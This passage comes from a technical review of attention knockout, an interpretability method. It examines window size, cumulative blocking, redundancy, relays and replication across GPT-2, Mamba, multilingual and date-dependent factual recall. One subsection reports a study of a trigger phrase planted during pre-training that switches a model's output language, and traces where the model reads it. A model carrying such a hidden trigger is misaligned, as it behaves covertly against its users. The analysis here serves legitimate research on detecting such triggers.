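The premises above don't support the converse of this argument, that if information the answer depends on crosses an edge, blocking that edge must lower the probability. So a flat part of the curve doesn't show that nothing important crosses there.

The curve can be flat at layers where information moves if the transfers are redundant, like the inputs to an OR gate. Suppose attention carries the same information from "Music" to "by" at layer 15 and again at layer 35, and either transfer is enough for the prediction. Blocking a window around one layer leaves the other transfer intact, so the curve can be flat at both.

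The drop in probability can also understate how much the model uses the information. One of the appendix prompts for GPT-J is "Edvard Grieg, playing the", where the expected answer is "piano". Even without the name, "playing the" makes "piano" a good guess. The last position could read a great deal about Grieg, and the model could use it, but removing that information might still lower the probability only a little. The answer to "Siemiatycze is located in the country of" depends far more on the subject.

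Geva and colleagues describe "specific disjointed stages in the computation", the first for the relation and the second for the subject. If this only describes where the dips are, the valid direction of the argument is enough, because each dip is evidence that something crosses there. But a reader may take it to mean that the last position gets nothing useful about the subject until the upper layers, and nothing useful about the relation after the lower ones. That reading relies on the flat parts of the curves, so it needs the converse, that nothing useful crosses where there is no dip.

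The gap between the two stages also varies between studies. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, ran nearly the same experiment with a narrower definition of the relation positions and found that the drops for the subject and the relation both fell within layers 10 to 20.

The leakage that Geva and colleagues acknowledge, in which information reaches the last position before the blocked layers, is a related problem. Their use of windows makes it less likely but cannot rule it out. A window of nine layers in GPT-2 leaves 39 others in which "by" can read "Music". (They also tried windows of one to 21 layers and found the same order throughout, with one exception for the relation in GPT-2.)

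They add that their main goal was to find critical edges, and that an edge is critical if removing it does harm, even if some information leaked past the block. This is a fair defence of the dips. Leakage gives the model another way to get the answer right, so it tends to make effects look smaller. If anything, the 60% fall understates how much the answer depends on what "by" reads from the subject. Leakage also makes the flat parts of the curve harder to interpret, because a small effect there could mean either that "by" did not need information from the subject at those layers or that it had already received it.

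## How the number of blocked layers changes the result

The result depends on how many layers the experimenter blocks at once. Endy and colleagues write that blocking too few layers may show little or no effect, because the model can move the information over several consecutive layers. They add that widening the window too far lowers the resolution until the curve no longer shows where the information moves.

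### Where the dip appears

Suppose that attention carries information from "Beats Music" to "by" at layers 20 and 24, and that either layer alone is enough to produce "Apple". The probability of "Apple" then falls only when the blocked window covers both layers. With k = 1, no window does, so the curve is flat. With k = 5, only the window centred on layer 22 covers both, so the curve dips only there. With k = 9, every window centred on layers 20 to 24 covers both, so the dip is five layers wide.

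The table compares this model with two others. One reads the subject only at layer 22. The other reads half of the necessary information at layer 20 and the rest at layer 24, so it needs both layers. The table lists the window centres at which blocking does harm.

| Where "by" reads the subject | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at layer 22 | 22 | 20–24 | 18–26 |
| At 20 and 24, both necessary | 20 and 24 | 18–26 | 16–28 |
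| At 20 and 24, either sufficient | none | 22 | 20–24 |

A single critical layer produces a plateau k layers wide, because k different windows contain it. A peak in the effect therefore identifies a range of layers rather than a single one. At k = 9, for example, the middle of the dip is at layer 22 in all three models, although two of them retrieve no information about the subject at that layer.

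The width of the dip is informative too. If every layer that matters is necessary by itself, cutting (k − 1)/2 layers off each end of the dip gives the range they lie in. For k = 9, that means cutting four layers from each end, which turns 18–26 into 22 and 16–28 into 20–24. In the last row of the table, the same calculation turns 20–24 into a range that starts at 24 and ends at 20, which is impossible. A dip narrower than the window is therefore a sign that blocking does harm only when it covers several layers together. (Real dips have sloping sides, so this is a rough guide.)

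Neighbouring points on the curve come from windows that share most of their layers. With k = 9, the windows centred on layers 22 and 23 have eight layers in common, so the curve will tend to look smooth even if the effects of single layers vary sharply. A 48-layer model has room for only five full nine-layer windows that don't overlap, so the 48 points on the plot contain much less independent evidence than they seem to.

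### Why small effects don't add up

Blocking a wide window can also have a much larger effect than blocking its layers one at a time, even if no layer compensates when another is blocked. Suppose the model has to choose between "Apple" and "Google", and the logit of "Apple" is 4 higher. Four layers each add 2 to this margin by reading the subject. Blocking one of them would reduce the margin to 2, so the model would still choose "Apple", but blocking all four would reduce it to −4, and the model would choose "Google".

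| Layers blocked | Margin in logits | Probability of "Apple" | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.982 | |
| One | 2 | 0.881 | −10% |
| Two | 0 | 0.500 | −49% |
| Three | −2 | 0.119 | −88% |
| All four | −4 | 0.018 | −98% |

The four single-layer effects sum to 41%, but blocking all four layers together lowers the prediction's probability by 98%. The gap comes from the softmax, which hardly lowers the probability of a confident prediction when the margin first starts to shrink. The layers are not redundant, meaning that none makes up for the loss of another, because each block removes exactly 2 logits whatever happens at the other layers.

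Adding up the single-layer effects can also overestimate the combined effect. If the margin had started at 0, blocking one layer would have reduced the probability by 76%. The four single-layer effects would then sum to 305%, but a probability can't fall by more than 100%.

Measured in logit difference, the effects of blocking the four layers one at a time add up to the effect of blocking them together. Each layer alone lowers the margin by 2, and all four together lower it by 8, from 4 to −4. A test of whether layers back each other up should therefore compare the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects in logit difference. If the joint effect is still much larger than the sum, the layers interact in some way.

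### What happened when researchers varied k

Geva and colleagues repeated their main experiment with windows of k = 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. The order of the two dips held in both models, and the effects grew with k. The exception was GPT-2 at k = 1, where blocking the relation made no significant difference to the prediction. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may process the relation over several layers.

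That seems likely, but it leaves open how the layers combine to produce the effect. They might compensate for one another, as layers 20 and 24 did in the first example, or each might make a small contribution, as in the second. A 4% fall per layer would be hard to see on a plot that also shows falls of 60%. Nine such falls sum to 36%, about the size of the relation effect at k = 9.

The effects grow with k, but this is weak evidence for any particular route, because a wider window contains every layer of the narrower one with the same centre, so blocking it will usually do more harm. Geva and colleagues say they expected this, because blocking more edges prevents the model from putting the input in context properly.

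The stable order of the two dips is better evidence, because widening the window would not by itself make the relation dip come first. In GPT-J, though, the largest windows add little to this evidence. Each full window covers 21 of the model's 28 layers and always includes layers 8 to 21, so their results can differ only because of the seven layers at each end of the model.

So the same k can be a narrow window in one model and a very wide one in another. The next table gives k as a share of model depth for the window sizes several studies settled on.

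| Model | Layers | k | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-J | 28 | 5 | 18% |
| Mamba-1 130M | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 3 | 11% |

#### Mamba

Using the same window size for every model can make small models seem to recall facts differently from large ones, because the window blocks a larger part of a small model. In the experiment in the Mamba row, knockout with nine-layer windows damaged the smallest models much more than the larger ones. Endy and colleagues then tried windows from 1 to 15 layers, and the small models behaved more like the large ones when the windows were smaller. Much of the apparent difference therefore came from the window size, so Endy and colleagues recommend smaller windows for smaller models.

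The last position depended on the subject at roughly the same layers across window sizes. Small windows gave short, sharp changes and large ones gave smoother, more spread-out curves, as expected from the first example.

Endy and colleagues plot each result at the first layer of the window, so a dip in their figures can only widen to the left as the window size k grows. If layer 15 is critical, the dip covers only layer 15 at k = 1, layers 7 to 15 at k = 9, and layers 1 to 15 at k = 15. Its middle moves from layer 15 to layer 8, although the model has not changed. If each result were plotted at the centre of its window, the dip would widen in both directions and its middle would stay at layer 15.

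#### Models with sound and video

Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on questions about who is speaking in a video. Windows of 1 and 3 layers gave shallow, noisy dips, which the researchers attribute to information getting around the narrow block through the remaining edges. A window of 11 layers gave a less distinct result. Windows of 7 and 9 layers both gave clear dips, and the researchers chose 7.

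One reason was that a wide window can hide what they call the recovery point, the place on the curve where blocking stops doing harm because the model has finished moving the information. Suppose the last critical layer in a 36-layer model is layer 31. With k = 7, the first harmless window is centred on layer 35. With k = 9, it is centred on layer 36, the end of the plot. With k = 11, even the window centred on layer 36 includes layer 31, so the curve never recovers.

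The other reason was that the researchers wanted to use the same k for models with 36 and 28 layers, and a window of nine would have covered almost a third of the 28-layer models.

This is a sensible way to choose k, but they picked the window that gave the most informative curves on one task and then reported that task among their main results. The clear dips on that task partly result from that choice, so the other four groups of questions in the main experiment are a fairer test.

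The number of runs required makes it hard to test many window sizes. With the procedure described earlier, testing six sizes in GPT-2 would take 865 runs per prompt, or more than a million for the 1,209 prompts in the original study.

#### Models with an image and a text that disagree

In some experiments, the conclusion depends less on k. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, plus an instruction about which one to follow. They blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking the instruction tokens' attention to the image or text did much more harm than blocking the generated tokens' attention to them. When they repeated the experiment with other window sizes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the values shifted slightly but the conclusion held.

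The main claim is about which route matters, and both routes are tested with the same k. That result is easier to reproduce at several window sizes than a result about which layer matters. Still, blocking the direct route with k = 3 could have a weak effect even if the model uses that route at many layers. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by also blocking the direct route across the deep layers where the decision forms, and the effect was still negligible.

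Their results also show that blocking a narrow window can greatly reduce performance. In an image-captioning test, they stopped the instruction tokens from attending to the image tokens in layers 14 to 16 only. The captions' score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 18.6 to 0.8. The number of layers an experimenter needs to block depends on the model and the route being blocked, so there is no reason to treat nine as a standard value.

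### A warning from activation patching

Activation patching also often uses windows of layers, and Zhang and Nanda measured how much this changes the results. In GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject of factual prompts and then restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring MLPs at once at the last subject position. They compared the result with the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs one at a time.

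The joint effect of blocking a window of layers was typically at least 20% larger at its peak than the sum of the single-layer effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the ratio was 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15, which became prominent with windows.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside it, which restoring a single layer cannot do. Or the layers may together perform an important step that none can perform alone. The shape of the softmax is unlikely to be the full explanation, because their comparison also included logit difference.

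Applying these ratios to attention knockout, for instance by dividing a 60% fall by 1.75, would be wrong. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the subject, whereas knockout removes attention edges at the last position. Their first explanation also requires a corrupted run, which knockout does not use.

Restoring layers and removing them give opposite results for the OR and AND gates described earlier. If two layers form an OR gate, the effects of restoring each one alone add up to twice the effect of restoring both, while the effects of removing each one alone add up to zero. With an AND gate, the pattern reverses. A window that exaggerates a peak in patching could therefore have a smaller effect in knockout than the sum of its layers' individual effects.

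In knockout too, an effect measured on a window should be attributed to the whole window. To measure the size of this problem, researchers would have to block each layer separately, sum the effects on logit difference over each window of k layers, and compare the sums with the windowed curve.

### Blocking from one end of the model

Experimenters can avoid choosing a fixed window size k by starting at one end of the model and blocking progressively more layers. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) defines two versions. Forward cumulative knockout blocks every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and reverse cumulative knockout blocks every layer from a chosen one up to the last.

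If blocking every layer from 25 upward doesn't change the result, the model needs no further information from the blocked positions after layer 24. This is stronger evidence than a flat stretch in a windowed curve, because the block leaves no later layer where the model could read the same information. If blocking every layer up to 19 doesn't change the result, reading from layer 20 onward is enough.

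Running them together can also reveal redundancy. The table shows when each kind of block begins to do harm in the three invented models from the start of this section.

| Where "by" reads the subject | Forward block does harm once it reaches | Reverse block does harm once it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Only at layer 22 | 22 | 22 |
| At 20 and 24, both necessary | 20 | 24 |
| At 20 and 24, either sufficient | 24 | 20 |

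#### A planted trigger phrase

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used both versions on a model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. During pre-training, its developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues removed the keys and values at the phrase's positions, a method similar to attention knockout, and measured how much the logits favoured French over English.

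Blocking single layers suggested that layers 0 and 17 were important. In the forward version, the model stayed firmly in English no matter how many layers were added to the block. Blocking layer 0 was enough to prevent the switch, so the rest of the curve doesn't show whether later layers matter. Any forward curve can have this problem when an early layer is critical.

The reverse version was more informative. Blocking only late layers had no effect, and the preference for French weakened gradually as the block extended back to layer 17. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that by this layer the model has read the phrase and stored the information at the last position. The lack of effect from blocking only late layers supports this kind of conclusion, but the gradual weakening complicates it, because blocking the layers above 17 should have had no effect if the model had nothing more to read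 after layer 17.

Activation patching in the same study places the transfer even earlier, at layers 3 to 7. The study doesn't reconcile the two results. The model may keep reading the phrase after layer 7, or removing so many keys and values may disrupt the model in other ways.

#### More blocking, less effect

Blocking more layers doesn't always have a larger effect. *ModaLens* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about a medical image with a written report beside it. Swapping the image changed the answer in 1.50% of cases with the report and 12.00% without it, so the report made the model less sensitive to the image.

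Blocking attention to the report from layer 20 upward raised the figure to 12.25%, about the same as removing the report. Blocking it from layer 0 upward raised it only to 7.75%, with an interval of 5.25% to 10.35%. Adding 20 layers to the block made the effect smaller. The paper itself warns against treating the extent of the intervention as the size of its effect. (Blocking one layer at a time never gave more than 2.50%.)

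Cumulative curves also have the softmax problem. In the example with four equal layers, extending the block one layer at a time lowers the probability by 10, 39, 39 and 10 percent of its original value, so the two middle layers appear to matter about four times as much as the outer two. Starting from the other end gives exactly the same pattern, so comparing the two curves would not reveal the error. The logit difference falls by the same amount, 2, at each step.

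Researchers sometimes choose a cumulative block to match another method. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) disables attention in every layer after a given one because it also uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector directly into a prediction and so in effect skips all later layers. The paper acknowledges that a windowed block might have restored more of the model's accuracy, but the cumulative block was enough to show that certain attention heads exist, which was the aim.

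### Choosing and reporting k

No single value of k suits every model, but the examples and sweeps above suggest a reasonable order of work.

1. **Block all layers first.** This tests whether the answer depends on the direct route at all. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses all-layer knockout for this purpose, single-layer knockout to see whether the dependence is local, and centred windows to stop information from bypassing a single blocked layer. If blocking everything has little effect, a dip in a narrower window needs a special explanation.

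2. **Then try single layers.** Zhang and Nanda recommend this for patching, and the reasoning applies equally to knockout: if one layer has a clear effect, there is no need to blur its position. A flat result is worth reporting too, because a dip that appears only in wider windows suggests that several layers are involved.

3. **Widen the window only until the dip is clear.** Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, worked this way with activation patching. Single-layer patches had only marginal effects in their 12-layer model, so they moved to blocks of two layers by two positions. They stopped there because it was enough and a larger block might have inflated the result. In a second, pre-trained model, single-layer patches already had a noticeable effect, so they kept those.

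4. **Choose k on prompts that won't appear in the results.** Otherwise the experimenter may pick the window that makes the expected pattern look cleanest. A few dozen prompts may be enough for the choice, which also keeps the cost down.

5. **For a model of a different depth, start from the same share of layers.** Nine of 48 layers corresponds to about five of 28. This is only a starting point, since a model with twice as many layers may not spread the same step over twice as many of them. The second model needs a sweep of its own.

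The report should give the window size k, the total number of layers in the model, whether the plot uses the centre or the first layer of each window, and what happens to windows at the model's first and last layers. It should also show the curves for at least one smaller and one larger window, and identify any dip by the layers that the window blocked.

Readers also need to know how much the result varies between prompts. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images distract a model, blocks attention in four fixed bands of layers. For the middle band, layers 9 to 17, it gives each effect with a 95% interval, computed by resampling the test items 10,000 times. It also reports how many of the model's errors each knockout corrected in every band, including those where the knockouts had little effect.

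## Whether other models and other facts show the same pattern

Geva and colleagues tested two models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, on short English sentences. Researchers have since tried knockout on newer transformers, on models with no attention layers, in other languages and on facts that depend on a date. The subject result has held up well. In every model where researchers tested it, blocking the last position from reading the subject of a stored fact impaired the answer most at middle or later layers. The effect of blocking the relation at early layers is much less consistent.

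### An edge in a model without attention

Mamba is a family of recurrent language models. A Mamba layer goes through the text from left to right and keeps a running summary, called the state, which it updates at every token. For one feature (one number in the layer's input vector), the calculation is:

x(t) = A(t) · x(t−1) + B(t) · u(t)

y(t) = C(t) · x(t)

Here u(t) is the feature's value at token t, x(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. A(t) controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, B(t) how much of the new value it adds, and C(t) how it reads the state.

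These equations contain no attention weight from "by" to "Music", but writing out the recurrence produces something similar. The output at position i is a sum over all positions j up to i:

y(i) = sum of M(i, j) · u(j), where M(i, j) = C(i) · A(i) · … · A(j+1) · B(j)

Suppose B and C are 1 and A is 0.5 at every token. "Music" comes three tokens before "by", so its entry is 0.5³, or 0.125. Endy and colleagues block the edge by setting this entry to zero. That removes the contribution of "Music" to the output at "by" and leaves the layer's outputs at other positions unchanged.

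If A were 0.9 instead, the entry would be 0.73, so a feature whose state decays slowly can carry much more information between distant tokens. Endy and colleagues tested whether this matters for factual information. Blocking the subject only in the slowest-decaying third of features had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all of them, while blocking it only in the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

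Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, had considered the same approach and judged it difficult. Before a token's features enter the state, a short convolution mixes them with those of the three tokens before it. Zeroing the entry for "Music" therefore leaves traces of it in the inputs at "is", "owned" and "by". The layer then applies a nonlinear function, which makes these traces hard to calculate and subtract. When the researchers removed only the direct entry, the model could often still use information from the blocked token.

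At the layers they wanted to block, they instead replaced the token's features before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This method is blunter because it hides the token from every later position, including possible relays.

Endy and colleagues reply that the simple version works well enough to reproduce the patterns seen in transformers. Both reports can be right, because a model can lose much of its confidence in an answer and still have some access to the blocked token. The leak probably makes the subject effects in Mamba look smaller than they are, especially in short prompts. In our example, "by" is close enough to "Music" for the convolution alone to connect them.

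### Mamba, Llama and Mistral

The main comparison tests Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on the same 672 CounterFact prompts. Blocking the subject in the late-middle layers lowered the answer's probability in every model. In plots for single prompts, Endy and colleagues found that the Mamba models were most sensitive around the subject tokens at roughly 70% of their depth. Smaller versions of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 also depended on the subject at late-middle layers, although the fixed window exaggerated the damage to the smallest ones.

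Sen Sharma and colleagues found a similar location with their blunter method. They tested the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 on 700 facts, using ten-layer windows. Hiding the subject did harm around layers 43 to 48 of 64 (67% to 75% of the way up) and also in the early layers. They suggest that in the early layers the model is still assembling the name from its tokens. The edge-based experiment would not detect that step because it leaves the links within the name intact.

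The relation results differ more. Unlike GPT-2, the Mamba models depend significantly on the relation positions only in later layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues, however, found that hiding the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers of Mamba lowered the probability by up to 50%. Their method also blocks information from passing between those tokens. Perhaps information passes between the relation words early, and the result reaches the last position later. If so, GPT-2 and Mamba differ in when information from the relation words reaches the last position, and both may start to process those words early. The two experiments also used different prompts, so this explanation needs a direct test.

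Some late knockouts in Mamba raise the probability of the correct answer. As the window for blocking the relation moves up through the last layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability first falls and then climbs sharply. Blocking the last position's link to itself in Mamba-1 also produces a rise, as described earlier, and one-layer windows show that this rise comes from the final layer alone.

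Endy and colleagues do not explain the rises. One possibility is that the final layer normally spreads some probability over alternative tokens, and the block prevents this. In all the test prompts, the correct answer already ranks first, so anything that sharpens the prediction would favour it. Repeating the experiment on prompts that the model gets wrong would help test this explanation. If the probability of the wrong first choice also rose to nearly 1, the final layer would seem to regulate confidence in general.

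Endy and colleagues also tested three variants of Llama 3 and two of Mistral, both transformer families, to check that the differences come from the architecture. All five show the late-middle subject effect, and the last position's attention to itself matters little in all of them. Nearly all are sensitive to losing the first token, as GPT-2 is.

The paper describes the transformers as sharing a pattern different from Mamba's, but does not list early reading of the relation among their shared traits. The added runs are therefore good evidence for the subject result in newer transformers but weak evidence for the relation result.

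### Other languages

*Paths Not Taken* tested one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Each window covered six layers, about a fifth of the model. The overlapping subject and relation dips in layers 10 to 20 looked very similar for English and non-English prompts. The prompts vary in word order. For example, "The official language in Canada is" has the country near the end, while the Chinese version begins with it.

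The researchers marked the relation tokens by hand. In "The main religion practiced in United States is", they marked "religion" and "practiced". The 2023 definition would also include "The", "main" and "in".

The hand-marked set leaves out the opening "The", so the relation curve can't include damage from blocking the first word. It also blocks fewer positions, which tends to make the effect smaller. The word "in" stays readable, and it may have picked up information from "religion" and "practiced" in earlier layers. The missing early relation dip could therefore come from the model, the prompts or the marking. In GPT-2, the early dip remained when the first token stayed readable, so blocking that token alone doesn't explain the dip. Testing both definitions on the same model and prompts would separate these explanations.

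Llama-3.2-3B answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly, and it is also unclear from the description of the knockout whether the researchers applied it only to the correctly answered prompts.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) allows a closer comparison with the original study. The researchers kept only correct answers, blocked all non-subject tokens before the last position as one set, and used windows of 18% of the layers. Two of their models, XGLM and EuroLLM, have the same general design as GPT-2. The third, mT5, is an encoder-decoder. One stack of layers reads the input, and a second produces the answer using the first stack's output through cross-attention, so the researchers blocked edges in the cross-attention.

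In all three models, the last position depended most on the subject at later layers, and the curves were fairly similar across languages. The non-subject tokens mattered throughout. In XGLM, blocking them did the most harm in the early layers but still did some through to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, the harm peaked twice, once in the early layers and once in the later ones.

These overlapping curves don't show which information arrives first, so Fierro and colleagues used activation patching. They took the vector at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and inserted it, at the same layer, into "The language spoken in Germany is". When the vector comes from certain middle layers, the model tends to answer "Berlin". At those layers, the vector contains the request for a capital but not yet the information about France.

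This supports the original finding that relation information reaches the last position before subject information, in models where knockout alone could not establish that order. The last position may receive enough information about the relation early and still keep attending to the other words for more.

### Facts that depend on the year

The prompts so far have a single expected answer for each subject and relation. Niwa and colleagues used dated prompts, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which require a model to take the year into account as well.

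They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with windows of nine layers. The question was which positions need to read the year, so they blocked three sets of edges:

| Reading position | Position read | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Cristiano Ronaldo") | "2010" | Large fall in early-to-middle layers |
| Relation ("played") | "2010" | Shallow dip in the middle layers |
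| Last position ("for") | "2010" | Large fall from the middle layers onward |

The model seems to use the year in two ways. In early layers, the subject positions attend to the year, and in later layers the last position attends to the subject, which by then carries information specific to Ronaldo in 2010. The last position also attends to "2010" directly.

Activation patching supports the view that information about the year passes through the subject. Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the last subject token from a prompt with one year and inserted it into the same prompt with another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's answer and hardly changed the others. An average "year difference" calculated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person or organisation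 in the prompt.

#### Do the two routes add up?

To test this, the researchers blocked all later positions from reading the year at every layer, then reopened the route through the subject, the direct route, or both. They scored each version by the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an answer from another year. The gain is the increase in this difference over the fully blocked version.

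If the two routes contribute independently, the gains from opening each one alone should sum to the gain from opening both. If either route alone gave the full gain, as in an OR gate, the sum would be twice the gain from opening both. If both routes were necessary for any gain, as in an AND gate, each separate gain would be zero.

In three models, the sum was within 5% of the joint gain. In the DeepSeek model it was 7% lower, a statistically significant difference. For individual prompts, the sum typically differed from the joint gain by 0.05 to 0.07 logits, compared with a median joint gain of 0.34 to 0.81. The two routes are therefore close to additive. Both raised the score in 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did.

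The two routes together account for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect. The rest depends on other positions, such as the relation words or the comma, attending to the year. These positions can contribute noticeably over the whole model even though blocking the relation positions in one window has little effect.

Niwa and colleagues also weakened the route through the subject to see whether the direct route became stronger. After they subtracted the effect of the intervention itself, they found no clear increase in any model.

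The balance between the routes depends on the relation. The route through the subject accounts for 64% to 75% of the sum of the two separate gains for political and other offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. Averages over many relations, including the CounterFact curves, can hide such differences.

The study does not include the original knockout, in which the last position cannot read the subject. The closest test is the subtraction experiment described earlier, which covered a selected tenth of the heads. It changed about 52% of the correct answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B and 67% in the DeepSeek model, compared with 63% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is strong evidence that the last position reads the subject directly in these models too. But the selected heads are spread across many layers, so the result doesn't show in which layers the reading happens.

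### Facts stated in the prompt

A model can also take a fact from its prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a prompt that names the user's dog, Pepper, and then asks for the name. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" in the question had no effect in any five-layer window. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the name in the prompt (interval 41% to 81%), but only in the last window, layers 23 to 27.

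The subject result doesn't hold for this prompt. The word "dog" in the question comes after "Pepper" and could have carried the name forward, but the model doesn't seem to use it that way. When the model has to recall a fact from training, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and the subject's name is the main clue to it.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) also concerns information in the prompt. It removed attention pathways in Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, while the model copied names. Blocking the surrounding words from attending to a name affected how well later tokens could copy it, even though those words did not generally store the name. This makes Qwen3-8B a natural candidate for the original experiment, but copying a name from the prompt is a different task from recalling a stored fact.

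### Newer architectures

Knockout is harder to apply to models that combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* used only activation patching on one such model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the grounds that no single edge can be removed in its recurrent layers.

In hybrid models, blocking the attention layers alone would not be enough to stop information from moving, because recurrent layers can carry it too. *The Key Handoff* (2026) examined four such models on prompts that link people or things to places. The researchers replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with memory that pointed to a different place, such as "kitchen" instead of "garden". In Nemotron-H, this raised the probability of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by a factor of 2.7. The effect grew when they skipped the last attention layer's update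 at the final token, so the information did not pass through that update.

Diffusion language models fill in masked positions and can use context from both directions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used activation patching on 194 examples and found that the important information stays at the subject until about layer 24, then moves to the answer position around layers 25 to 28. This resembles the late subject effect, although patching doesn't identify which edges carry the information.

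Models can also differ in how they process the subject before the last position reads it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, set the outputs of attention or MLP modules at the last subject token to zero over five layers. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the early MLPs contributed most to building up information about the subject. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention contributed more. Two models could therefore both show a late subject dip while processing the subject quite differently in earlier layers.

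### How general the subject result is

The next table lists the models in which researchers blocked the last position from reading the subject of a stored fact. In every row, the subject matters most at middle or later layers, but the results for the relation vary.

| Model | Parameters | Where the relation or other non-subject words matter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 355 million to 1.5 billion | Mostly early |
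| GPT-J | 6 billion | Mostly early |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | Layers 10–20, like the subject |
| XGLM | 7.5 billion | Most early, but throughout |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | Early and late |
| mT5 | 3.7 billion | Early and late |
| Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | 130 million to 2.8 billion | Late |
| Falcon-Mamba | 7 billion | Late |

The five added Llama 3 and Mistral variants also show the subject effect. The effect appears across a wide range of designs, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of GPT-2. But "middle or later" is a broad description, and the studies place and size their windows differently, so they don't establish a common depth at which information moves from the subject.

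The largest model in the table has 9 billion parameters. Endy and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, so their Llama and Mistral variants were probably small too. The result remains untested in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token.

The prompts are also narrow. Most are short sentences that name the subject once and stop just before the answer. A user might write "the headphone company that Dr. Dre co-founded" or ask a follow-up question several paragraphs after mentioning Beats Music. The model might also write its reasoning first, which would give the last position many more earlier positions to read from. Repeating the knockout on these prompts would show whether the model still reads directly from the first mention of the subject or gets the information from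 later text.

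## When blocking does little: other routes and backup

When a knockout hardly changes the probability of "Apple", the blocked edges may still carry important information when the model runs normally. During the knockout, information about the subject may reach the "by" position at layers outside the window, or through another position. The rest of the model may also compensate for the loss. These cases look the same on the curve, and distinguishing them takes different experiments.

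### Reading before or after the window

If the window covers layers 20 to 28 of GPT-2 XL, a head at "by" may already have copied information from "Music" at layer 12. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage.

Information can also cross after the window. Blocking attention leaves the vector at "Music" unchanged, so a head at layer 35 can still read it.

The reading at layer 12 is identical in both runs because it happens before the intervention. The reading at layer 35 may differ, because the query at "by" depends on the vector at "by", which the block has changed. If that vector ordinarily points to "Apple" by layer 35, the head there may attend mostly to positions other than "Music". If the block has kept "Apple" out of the vector, the head may attend to "Music".

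A flat curve could therefore mean redundancy, where the model always takes information from the subject twice, or self-repair, where it does so a second time only when the first attempt fails. One way to distinguish them is to keep the block in place while fixing the outputs of all later heads at their values from a run without the block. If the model always takes information from the subject at layer 35, the fixed output still contains that information and the probability of "Apple" stays high. If the later head does this only in response to the block, fixing its output prevents the response and the probability falls.

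Blocking all 48 layers rules out leakage along the direct route, but it does nothing about routes through other positions.

### Relays

A relay can carry information about the subject to the last position in these steps:

1. At layer 8, "owned" reads "Music", so the vector at "owned" now holds something about Beats Music.
2. Between layers 9 and 24, this information stays in the running vector at "owned", where the MLPs may develop it further.
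3. At layer 25, "by" reads "owned" and picks the information up.

The edge from "by" to "Music" plays no part in this, so blocking it at every layer leaves the relay intact.

A cleaner way to close the relay is to block "is" and "owned" from reading "Beats" and "Music", which leaves "by" free to read the relation. The block has to include "is", because the information could otherwise go from "Music" to "is", then to "owned", then to "by". Blocking "by" from reading "is" and "owned" would also close the relay, but it would cut off the relation too, and a fall in probability could come from either loss.

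The table shows what the blocks would do in four invented models. In each, information about the subject adds 6 to the logit of "Apple" relative to its closest competitor, and every block covers all layers.

| How the subject reaches "by" | Loss from blocking the direct route | Loss from blocking the relays | Loss from blocking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Through relays only | 0 | 6 | 6 |
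| Either route is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half by each route | 3 | 3 | 6 |

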